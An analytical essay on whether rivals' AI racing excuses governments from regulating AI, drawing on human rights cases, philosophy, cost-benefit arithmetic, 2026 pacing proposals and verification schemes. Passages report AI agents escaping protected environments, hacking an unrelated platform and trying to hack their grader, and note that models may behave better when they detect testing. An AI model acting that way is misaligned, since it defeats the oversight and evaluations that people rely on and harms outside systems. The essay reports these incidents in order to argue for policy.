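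These rulings make "others do it too" a poor legal answer on its own. Applying them to AI is again an inference, and the comparison is weakest where one country's activity can replace another's. If the Netherlands emits a million fewer tons and foreign factories emit 200,000 more as a result, total emissions still fall by 800,000 tons. But if an American company withholds a dangerous model and a Chinese company releases an equally dangerous one two months later, the American company's restraint may have delayed the danger by only two months.

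How much foreign competition matters depends on the rule. If the United States required AI systems in its hospitals to resist tampering, patients there would be safer whatever China did. A ban on developing a certain kind of model protects people only until someone else builds one. The hospital rule would clearly have a real prospect of reducing harm. The ban might too, if the delay gave people time to repair vulnerable software, but a government could more easily dispute that.

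Judges in climate cases could also rely on an exceptional body of agreed science and on targets that governments had accepted in treaties, while AI has nothing comparable. The Strasbourg court warned that climate change differs from the environmental problems in its earlier cases and calls for its own approach, so a lawyer could not simply apply the reasoning of the Swiss judgment to AI.

### How much a government may weigh

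*Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003) is the case most favorable to a government under competitive pressure. People living near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights ruined their sleep. The British government replied that competing airports, such as those in Paris and Amsterdam, had looser restrictions, and that tighter ones at Heathrow would put British airlines at a serious disadvantage. The European Court of Human Rights found, by twelve votes to five, that Britain had not violated the residents' right to respect for their homes and private lives. The court accepted that a government may weigh the economic benefits of night flights against the noise, and noted that the authorities had studied the problem and limited the flights.

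So a court can take competition seriously. *Hatton*, however, was about residents near Heathrow losing sleep. A year later, the European Court of Human Rights decided the Turkish case, in which residents of Ümraniye had died. It cited *Hatton* for the wide discretion that states have in difficult technical fields, but still ruled against Turkey. An economic interest counts for more when the harm is milder and the remedy more expensive. It could help a government defend its rejection of a costly rule on irritating chatbots, but would help much less if the government had ignored a cheap safeguard against mass casualties.

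States also have a wide choice of means. In the Swiss case, the court allowed states more discretion over how to reach climate goals than over whether to set adequate ones. By analogy, a government might choose liability, licensing or inspections to deal with a dangerous AI system, and a court would seldom require a particular one. Human rights law gives little support to the claim that a state must adopt a particular bill or impose a pause on frontier development.

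American constitutional law is far less demanding. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled that the county had not violated the Constitution. Its guarantee of due process limits what the government may do to people but, with narrow exceptions such as for prisoners, does not require the government to protect them from one another. If officials had no constitutional duty to rescue a child they knew was in danger, a court is very unlikely to find that Congress has a duty to regulate AI.

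State constitutions can go further. Montana's explicitly grants a right to a clean and healthful environment. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), the state's highest court upheld a challenge by young residents to a law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. The court rejected the argument that Montana's emissions made little difference to the world's climate. But people worried about AI generally have no comparable explicit right to rely on.

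The United States has duties under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but hardly anyone can enforce them in court. When the Senate approved the treaty, it declared that American judges could not directly enforce its main provisions. Neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. The two countries that dominate frontier AI are therefore much safer from legal challenge than Switzerland or the Netherlands, although the United States is still bound by the treaty.

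Critics of AI in the United States have therefore sued the companies that develop it. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is based on a California business statute and names no government as a defendant, so even a complete victory would not establish that a government must regulate AI.

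### The law written for AI

Courts have applied human rights law to AI, but mostly to systems that governments used. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia after the Moscow police had used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. Both cases concern a state's duty not to violate rights itself, so they do not settle what it must do about a private developer.

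UN bodies have come closer to that question. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, in its General Comment 25 (2021), told states to regulate businesses in the digital environment, which it defined to include AI. The UN Human Rights Committee said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life. It made no exception for a state whose enemy is building such weapons, though it was addressing military systems rather than general-purpose models.

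The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is the only binding treaty devoted to AI and human rights. It requires countries to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with measures that depend on how severe and how likely the harm is. Governments must apply its principles to their own AI systems. For private companies, they can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures" that address the risks.

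The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows how governments have used that choice. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union said it would meet the obligation through its AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argued that the treaty's lack of clarity about the private sector threatens legal certainty. The objection is serious because private companies build nearly all frontier models.

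The exemptions matter even more to governments that fear falling behind. The treaty does not cover national defense, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, called the treaty's obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them. A government that regards the whole AI race as a security matter could try to claim the security exemption for much of its AI activity. It would still have its older duties, because the exemption rests on the assumption that security activities comply with international human rights law.

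Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition could matter for frontier AI. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, hundreds of AI agents escaped from supposedly protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform, and the company did not discover it for days. Testing an unreleased model would probably not be exempt if it carried a similar danger.

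The convention does not bind anyone yet because it has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member of the Council. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

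Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that regulation can serve human rights only where a government can enforce rules on the main developers, has frontier AI development within its jurisdiction, and is firmly committed to those rights. He finds that the European Union has the commitment but little of the technology, the United States has the technology but weak rules, and China has the technology and strong control but subordinates rights to the Communist Party. He may underrate Europe's power over companies that want European customers, but that power covers only what those companies do in the European market. Most of the models come from countries where the people at risk have the least chance of holding a government accountable in court.

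## Whether a rival's failure to act lessens a moral duty

People who cannot sue their government may still have a moral claim to its protection. Under human rights law, one state's failures mostly do not release another from its duties. Moral philosophers are more divided. Thomas Hobbes, for example, argued that nobody has to behave well when others do not and doing so would ruin them.

### Hobbes on the danger of complying alone

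The best philosophical case that competition excuses a government comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Chapter 15 describes "laws of nature", which are rules that reasonable people would want everyone to follow because they keep people alive. They include keeping agreements, making room for others and treating them as equals. Hobbes wrote that these laws always bind a person's intentions but "not always" their conduct. He reasoned that rules meant to preserve life cannot require someone to keep every promise where nobody else does, because that person would "make himself a prey to others".

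Hobbes thought a government could end this insecurity within its borders by punishing people who break agreements. No such power stands above governments, and he compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. So an AI company in California could not use his excuse to avoid a rule that binds all its American competitors, but the American government might use it when competing with China.

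Hobbes's excuse covers only restraint that would bring "certain ruin", and a country that would lose a few weeks to safety testing is not facing ruin. The excuse also concerns restraint owed to people who might prey on those who show it, whereas a safety rule mainly protects a government's own people, who pose no such threat. To use the excuse to deny them that protection, a government would have to show that a rival would harm them more than the missing rule does, which is the race-first argument again.

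Hobbes held that even people who may break the rules in practice must still want them to take effect, and must make "an unfeigned and constant endeavour" toward that end. His most basic law of nature tells them to seek peace. A government that proposed talks on AI only to gain time would break that law, because Hobbes counted a hostile purpose as a breach even when the act itself looks correct. The excuse for not complying also ends once someone has "sufficient security" that others will comply. Anyone who still refuses "seeketh not peace, but war". If inspectors could reliably check a rival's data centers, a government could no longer cite its fear of being the only one to comply.

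Hobbes also considered a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement when the prize is power so great that nobody can retaliate. Some people hope for roughly that kind of lead in AI. Hobbes replied that a gamble likely to end in destruction is foolish even if it succeeds, and that a known cheat cannot count on allies. A state far enough ahead would not need allies, but no government can be sure in advance that it will be that state.

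In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin reaches a similar conclusion without Hobbes's bleak view of life outside the state. He argues that other people's unwillingness to do a joint task excuses someone only if that person would take part when the others did. So if two governments are both unwilling to limit AI jointly, neither is excused by the other's unwillingness. A government that ruled out every joint limit in advance would lose this excuse, but one that rejected a particular scheme could keep it if it were ready to accept another.

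### "If we do not, someone else will"

Even a government in no danger might argue that its restraint would achieve nothing. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considered a scientist who could take a job working on chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. People used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa, and Glover noted that it could equally excuse a hired killer.

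He still thought it was hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judged acts by their consequences. The difficulty, as Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, is that such a person can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, and so may have to excuse each of many acts that together do great harm.

Glover first separated acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has clearly robbed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet all of them still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a country cannot dismiss its contribution to a worldwide AI risk merely because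 the contribution is small.

The bean example does not refute the scientist's argument, because refusing the job would not reduce the harm at all if an equally able colleague took it. Glover therefore considered the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against chemical weapons without seeming hypocritical. Similarly, a government that requires safety tests learns how to run them, and it can urge other governments to require them without seeming hypocritical.

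Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When a small party gains votes, more people think it could win, and it gains more votes. Similarly, a currency can collapse as buyers lose confidence. If each government that drops an AI safety rule makes the next more willing to drop its own, the first government does more damage than its own developers cause. Glover conceded that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins.

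Side effects can also favor taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might achieve almost nothing by refusing it, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. On AI, the United States and China are in Russell's position, while a small country without a frontier developer is closer to the obscure scientist.

Glover largely dismissed the question "What if everyone did that?" A state that used it to decide what to do in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone, and its enemies might then destroy it. He was also wary of the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, but not through him, because other people may suffer when one person refuses to do wrong. That is a fair objection to a country that gives up AI only to avoid blame, but it does not apply to a safety rule that protects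 someone.

He did accept one complaint about fairness, that failing to do one's part can unfairly burden others. Someone who stops pushing a stalled car makes the work harder for everyone else, but a person who skips an election that their party is sure to win burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes, objects that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. Governments can mostly leave that dispute aside, because a country that skips safety rules may burden countries that keep them by taking their customers.

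### Doing a fair share when others do nothing

Other people's failures can also leave more work for those willing to help. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from the philosopher Peter Singer in which ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults stand on the shore. Any one adult could save all the children. If nine adults walk away, must the tenth save one child or all ten?

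Many people would say ten, as they would if a fallen tree had kept the other nine adults from the shore. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that each person owes only the share that would fall to them if everyone took part. He sees helping others as a responsibility that people hold together, and thinks it unfair to make those who comply cover for those who do not. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, points out that no one's share of the world's rescues would be large if everyone did theirs, which helps explain why the extra burden can seem unjust.

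Miller's *Taking up the slack?* (2013) extends the question to states that agree on fishing quotas or emissions targets and then see others ignore them. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain, he objects to shifting the burden onto those who comply because the shirkers, unlike a fallen tree, are responsible for what they do. Neither philosopher would simply leave nine children to drown. Murphy allows that his limit may not apply in some special emergencies, and Miller thinks the tenth adult has a humanitarian duty to save the others, though not a duty of justice.

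Murphy's limit gives a government little reason to regulate AI less. It caps what a conscientious country must do, but the country must still do its own share. If China tested none of its models, the United States would still have to test its own, though not twice as strictly to make up for China's failure.

The cap itself is open to doubt. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a philosophy blog post, replies that people in need should not suffer for others' failings either, and that they have far more at stake. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add a variation in which one adult quickly saves all ten children, leaving the other nine adults with nothing to do. What each person owes therefore depends on what others have done, and it is hard to see why others' failures could never increase it.

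The pond example also fits AI poorly. Miller (2008), in a lecture on climate change, looked for principles that would tell each party what to do, so that none could pass the responsibility to another. Governments can divide emissions cuts by the ton, but they have not agreed on any such division for AI safety. Murphy's limit also applies only to duties to help. Each person has a duty not to harm others, however others behave. A government that subsidizes its AI companies and shields them from lawsuits is more like someone whose boat has knocked the children into the pond than like a bystander, so the duty not to harm applies to it.

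In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, the political theorist Laura Valentini argues that others' failures can sometimes remove even the duty to do one's own share. She imagines a small country that delays building projects at home to help pay for new global institutions. Its partners then pull out, and the money goes to waste. She concludes that nobody has a duty of justice to make a sacrifice that is obviously pointless because others will not cooperate.

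Valentini attaches strict conditions to this argument, which limit how far a government could use it to justify dropping its AI rules. It must be nearly certain that acting would be pointless, because doubt alone does not cancel the duty. Countries should normally signal that they are willing to act, because if they all stay silent, each will conclude that cooperation is hopeless. She also hints that actors as influential as China or the United States may not be able to use the excuse. She is writing about the duty to build and reform institutions, and she thinks a capable state still owes justice directly to its own members. Her argument would help a small country decide whether to fund a global AI regulator, but it would not release that country from its duty to protect its own hospital patients.

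Valentini and Goodin would disagree about another of her cases, in which a boulder traps a couple in a cave. A group of tourists could move it together, but none is willing to help, and they all know it. Valentini thinks that no tourist breaks a duty to push, because pushing alone would be useless, though all are morally defective. Under Goodin's principle, they would not have that excuse. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, goes further and argues that there is sometimes a reason to play one's part even when the others will not. Goodin's answer seems to fit governments best, because they can talk to each other and are unwilling to act partly because of what they expect the other side to do.

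### How much of the harm moves abroad

Whether an AI rule is pointless depends heavily on replacement, the share of a harmful activity given up in one country that developers in another take up.

Suppose an AI accident would do $500 billion of damage to a country's people, and a safety rule costing $4 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of that accident by 2 percentage points. If nothing replaces the risk the rule removes, the rule prevents an average of 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion, of damage a year. The country's net gain is $6 billion a year.

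Now let *r* stand for replacement, and assume that the activity is just as dangerous to the country's people when it happens abroad. The rule then saves only (1 − *r*) × $10 billion, so it is worth having if

(1 − *r*) × $10 billion > $4 billion

That is true as long as *r* is below 60 percent. At 30 percent the country still gains $3 billion a year, and at 90 percent it loses $3 billion.

The threshold depends on how much the rule costs. If the same protection cost $500 million, it would pay for itself until replacement reached 95 percent, so the argument that someone else will build it anyway is much stronger against expensive rules than cheap ones. The threshold also depends on how dangerous the foreign developers are. If they were twice as dangerous, the rule would stop paying for itself at 30 percent replacement, and above 50 percent it would increase the total risk. If foreign developers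 needed a year to catch up, the country would gain the full $6 billion in that year even if they later replaced everything, so a temporary rule could be better than either a permanent rule or none.

Replacement is often near zero for harms from products used domestically. If a government bans schools from using chatbots that encourage self-harm, and the ban covers foreign products, a Chinese company cannot restore the harm by building another one. Replacement may be high for dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered virus or a cyberattack, which can reach the same victims wherever the model was built. But it still requires a rival that is able and willing to build an equally dangerous model, so a long lead would keep replacement low for a while. Chinese competition is therefore a much weaker reason to drop rules on school chatbots than to drop rules on models that could help someone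 engineer a virus.

The example leaves out any harm from a rival's victory, which race-first advocates fear most. If the rule also raised the yearly chance of a rival's dominance by one in a thousand, and that dominance would do $10 trillion of harm, the rule would cost another $10 billion a year. Its costs would then exceed its benefits even without replacement. If the increase were one in ten thousand, the added cost would be $1 billion, and the benefits would still exceed the costs as long as replacement stayed below 50 percent. Nobody knows these numbers that precisely. The example also ignores Glover's spirals. If other governments copied the rule, dangerous activity abroad would shrink, and the rule would save more than $10 billion.

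A sum of gains and losses also leaves out what people can claim as a right. At 70 percent replacement, the rule prevents $3 billion of damage at a cost of $4 billion, so it fails the test. But AI companies and their customers may bear much of the cost, while the damage may fall on people who have never used AI. A factory may not poison its neighbors just because filters would cost more than the neighbors' medical bills. If people have a similar right to protection from AI, the government may owe them the rule even though it costs more than it saves.

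That right does not help much when replacement is complete, because the rule then protects nobody. The government would have to protect its people in another way, such as by strengthening their defenses or trying to change what its rival does.

### Making it possible for others to comply

Several philosophers think that when others fail to act, those who are willing should address the causes of that failure. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, lists six possible responses to countries that neglect their climate duties, including accepting a weaker target and making the emissions cuts that others neglect. He most fully develops the option of changing incentives so that more countries comply. Cheap clean energy does this, because even a government that cares little about the climate may buy it to save money.

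A government could do something similar for AI without waiting for a treaty. It could pay for safety tests that are fast and cheap enough for any developer to run, and publish the methods. It could also develop ways to check a rival's compliance without exposing trade secrets, which would provide some of the security that Hobbes thought people needed before they could safely comply.

Caney thinks that these duties grow with an actor's power and opportunities, so they would be greatest for the United States and China. He adds that everyone should at least signal willingness to cooperate. Goodin is more cautious. In the summary of a talk, *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, he denies that people have any general duty to help others do their duty, but argues that they have a duty to let them. A government that threatened tariffs against a country for testing AI models would breach even that modest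 duty, and would mainly wrong the people the tests protect.

A government could abuse the duty to seek cooperation by promising to regulate as soon as everyone else does and then waiting forever. That promise would not excuse it from adopting rules that protect people whatever rivals do, such as the one on school chatbots. For dangers that cross borders, the government's sincerity would depend on the terms it offered. Hobbes held that people making peace may not keep any right they would deny to the others. An American proposal that froze Chinese AI development while letting American companies continue would fail that test, as would a Chinese proposal that exempted China's military laboratories.

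## The case for limits that rivals adopt together

A government can regulate school chatbots on its own, but if it limits the speed of frontier AI development, a rival that ignores the limit may build the same dangerous systems anyway. Supporters of joint limits accept this, but conclude that the government still has a duty to protect its people. For these systems, they argue, competition means that the government must seek limits that rivals adopt too. In 2026 several heads of leading AI companies came to share much of this view.

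### From testing to pacing

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He wanted to confine that power to four areas of risk and protect it from political favoritism. To deal with foreign rivals, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among themselves, deny them to outsiders and coordinate their safety rules, but he did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

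OpenAI raised that possibility the same month. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes a post in which Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for an international organization, partly to let the world take "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good, if it were possible.

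In July, employees of the companies jointly asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to back international work on the methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The statement was published with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and had almost 1,400 by mid-September.

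In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked for preparations for a slowdown, and people could sign it without believing that the time for one had come. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced a count of signatures by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It listed 546 employees of Anthropic, 350 of OpenAI and 199 of Google DeepMind, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of each organization's staff. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

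By September, Amodei did believe so, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had attacked Hugging Face, a platform unrelated to their task, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

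He had rejected a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. When Amodei returned to the plan in November, he described this last step as seeking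 cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

### Why nobody wants to slow down first

*Pacing the Frontier* states that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A national law can relieve that pressure between domestic competitors, but relieving it between countries would require an agreement and some way of checking that others keep it.

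How much assurance a government needs that its rival will pace AI development depends on how it values the possible outcomes. Suppose it rates them on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 4 to both governments pacing, 2 to both racing, and 1 to pacing alone. If the chance that the rival paces is *p*, pacing has an expected value of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*.

If the government assigns a value of 3 to racing while its rival paces, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is better whenever *p* is above one half. The government would therefore slow down if it had good evidence that its rival was doing the same, and inspections could provide that evidence.

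If the government instead wants to dominate so badly that it gives 5 to racing while its rival paces, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is one point more than pacing however trustworthy the rival is. Inspections alone would not persuade this government to pace. But if other countries imposed a penalty worth 2 points on anyone who raced while the rest paced, the 5 would fall to 3, and pacing would again be better whenever *p* was above one half.

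So supporters of joint limits need inspections in both cases and penalties in the second. It is uncertain which case describes Washington and Beijing, and each may misjudge the other.

### Why the companies don't simply agree among themselves

Sacks replied to Amodei that AI companies do not need permission to hold back a dangerous model. Some politicians who favor regulation also wanted the companies to act first. In a September 4 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a pacing framework among themselves.

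Companies can do part of this alone. Anthropic invited evaluators in without waiting for a law, and Gibson reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) that OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies invest so little in safety that each would benefit from doing more, whatever its competitors did. A long slowdown is much harder alone. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht pointed out that the world still faces almost as much risk if one major developer refuses to take part.

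An agreement among the companies could also be illegal, even if its purpose is safety. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly deprives customers of better ones. A professional society of engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the engineers could not defend their rule by claiming that competition itself was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could probably defend a shared method of testing more easily than a shared limit on how fast they improve their products.

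This difficulty had already arisen in 2023, before the calls of 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from that year, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model showed dangerous capabilities in a test would pause work on it, and other developers would pause similar work. The companies could do this voluntarily, by contract or through a shared auditor, but antitrust law was a serious obstacle. In another version, the government would require the pause. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and they may lawfully lobby for one together. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for governments to act rather than leave the matter to the companies.

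### Who would watch the evaluators

Karpf objects that Amodei's plan lets the industry shape its own oversight. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors, and that banks face heavy fines. He expects evaluators at an AI company to sit beside engineers who earn perhaps five times as much, and eventually to apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

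This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation. It applies equally to the internal controls and audits that six companies promised in the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It is much weaker against evaluation required by law, which Amodei also wants, because a government could charge developers a fee, choose the evaluators itself and bar them for some years from working for companies they had inspected.

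Amodei's proposals give some evidence about his motives. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and thinks that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. An executive who wanted a lenient regulator would more likely ask for the opposite. But Amodei also favors tighter limits on Chinese access to chips, which would help his company commercially.

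The wish for a slower pace extends beyond the leading companies. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

### Whether slowing down is necessary

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is less convinced that pacing is needed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much automation would speed up AI development. Their doubt is reasonable, because automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments and would have to wait for the results. If automation speeds up development only modestly, pacing would delay medicines and other benefits without adding much safety.

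The Institute for Progress nevertheless recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The July signatories requested something similar. The two groups disagree about how likely it is that a slowdown will be needed, but both want governments to be able to carry one out.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the July statement was far too timid. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse but begin by praising the commutes it could offer. He wanted them to say that society may need to stop automated research before it runs out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that many of the signatories would not have signed a statement with the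 word "stop" in it.

### China, and slowing down without it

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes this partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. He suggested to Leicht that Beijing might change its position if Chinese companies began to see catastrophic risks in their own models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did not expect a treaty soon but argued that recent accidents with AI agents had made avoiding the subject more foolish than raising it.

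A deeper problem, according to Salib (2026) in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling, to give it a reason to accept limits that bind both countries. In the numerical example, such a threat would lower the value of racing.

Amodei's combination of export controls and cooperation has the same problem. The United States could offer to ease the controls in return for inspections. But if it insists on keeping them whatever China does, it is asking China to accept both a slower pace and a lasting disadvantage, which China could reasonably regard as agreeing to lose the race.

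Some critics think that the United States doesn't need China's agreement. The newsletter essay *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and considers whether that country could set the pace of AI progress alone. Coordination is necessary only if China would otherwise overtake the United States. If the American lead is large enough, Congress could slow every American company by law and still keep the country ahead of China. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies train their models on answers from American ones. If they do, the argument is stronger, because slowing American companies would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

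The government has also shown that it can hold models back. It blocked two of Anthropic's models in June, and it raised concerns that forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, a country can use its lead to pause for safety work only for a limited time, and it would have to rebuild the lead before pausing again. Acting alone could therefore provide time to negotiate an agreement, but it could not permanently replace one.

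The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gives another reason for thinking that states can act without trusting each other. He argues that an AI system nobody can control would be as dangerous to the government of the country that built it as to everyone else. The American and Chinese governments would therefore each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building one. If he is right, racing ahead alone would score 1 in the numerical example rather than 3 or 5, and a government would have much less to gain from cheating.

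Tegmark's argument works only to the extent that governments believe the danger is real and near. It also covers only systems that would escape control. Each government would still want to be the first to have a model that stayed reliably under its owner's control and could disable a rival's power grid. To limit such models, governments would need an actual agreement and a way to know whether others were keeping it.

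### What inspectors could check

An agreement on pacing would require inspectors to check, at least, where the large computing sites are, what developers run on them, and whether the resulting models have passed their safety tests.

Training sites are the easiest part to monitor. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which together draw as much electricity as a city and give off heat. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and governments could also track the chips from the factory because only a few companies make them. A country can do some of this without its rival's permission. Smuggled chips or an underground site would be harder to find.

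Finding out what the chips are doing usually requires cooperation. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could then check that the recorded training would produce the saved copies. They would need to check only a sample. If 1 percent of the work at a declared site is forbidden training, inspectors who check 300 randomly chosen pieces of work have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all of it.

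Such checks depend on repeating a calculation and getting the same answer, which is hard because different chips may round numbers differently. Mowshowitz mentions recent work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them.

Inspectors must be sure that the model they tested is the one the company uses, which they can confirm with a digital fingerprint of the model. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the test was sound, however, and a capable model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

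In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Technical researchers are more guarded. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, relying on security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Combining several methods would make cheating difficult, but some of the equipment had not yet been built or thoroughly tested. In September 2026, Singer still called the science of verification "nascent".

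The July signatories want to control the pace of automated research, which is especially hard. That research consists largely of AI agents writing code and running many small experiments, which may look much like ordinary commercial use of the same chips. Counting the largest training runs would miss most of it. Evaluators inside the companies could see more, but both China and the United States would have to admit them to their companies.

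### A treaty with penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of countries restraining a profitable technology together. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while European producers carried on. American manufacturers feared that further rules at home would favor foreign competitors, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest U.S. producer, announced its support for international limits. An AI company that wants its rivals to slow down too is in a similar position.

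The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol worried that some countries would stay outside the treaty, keep making CFCs and attract the factories that members had closed. The treaty therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each new member made the outside market smaller and staying out less profitable. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations now belongs, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it covers.

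Even this treaty had to deal with cheating. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air samples had revealed the illegal production before any inspector entered a factory. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement.

An AI agreement could restrict trade in chips as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in refrigerators. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that would not accept limits. The threat would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips, and it weakens as China's chip industry improves. The Montreal negotiators also offered latecomers more time and money, whereas American proposals for China have so far contained more threats than offers.

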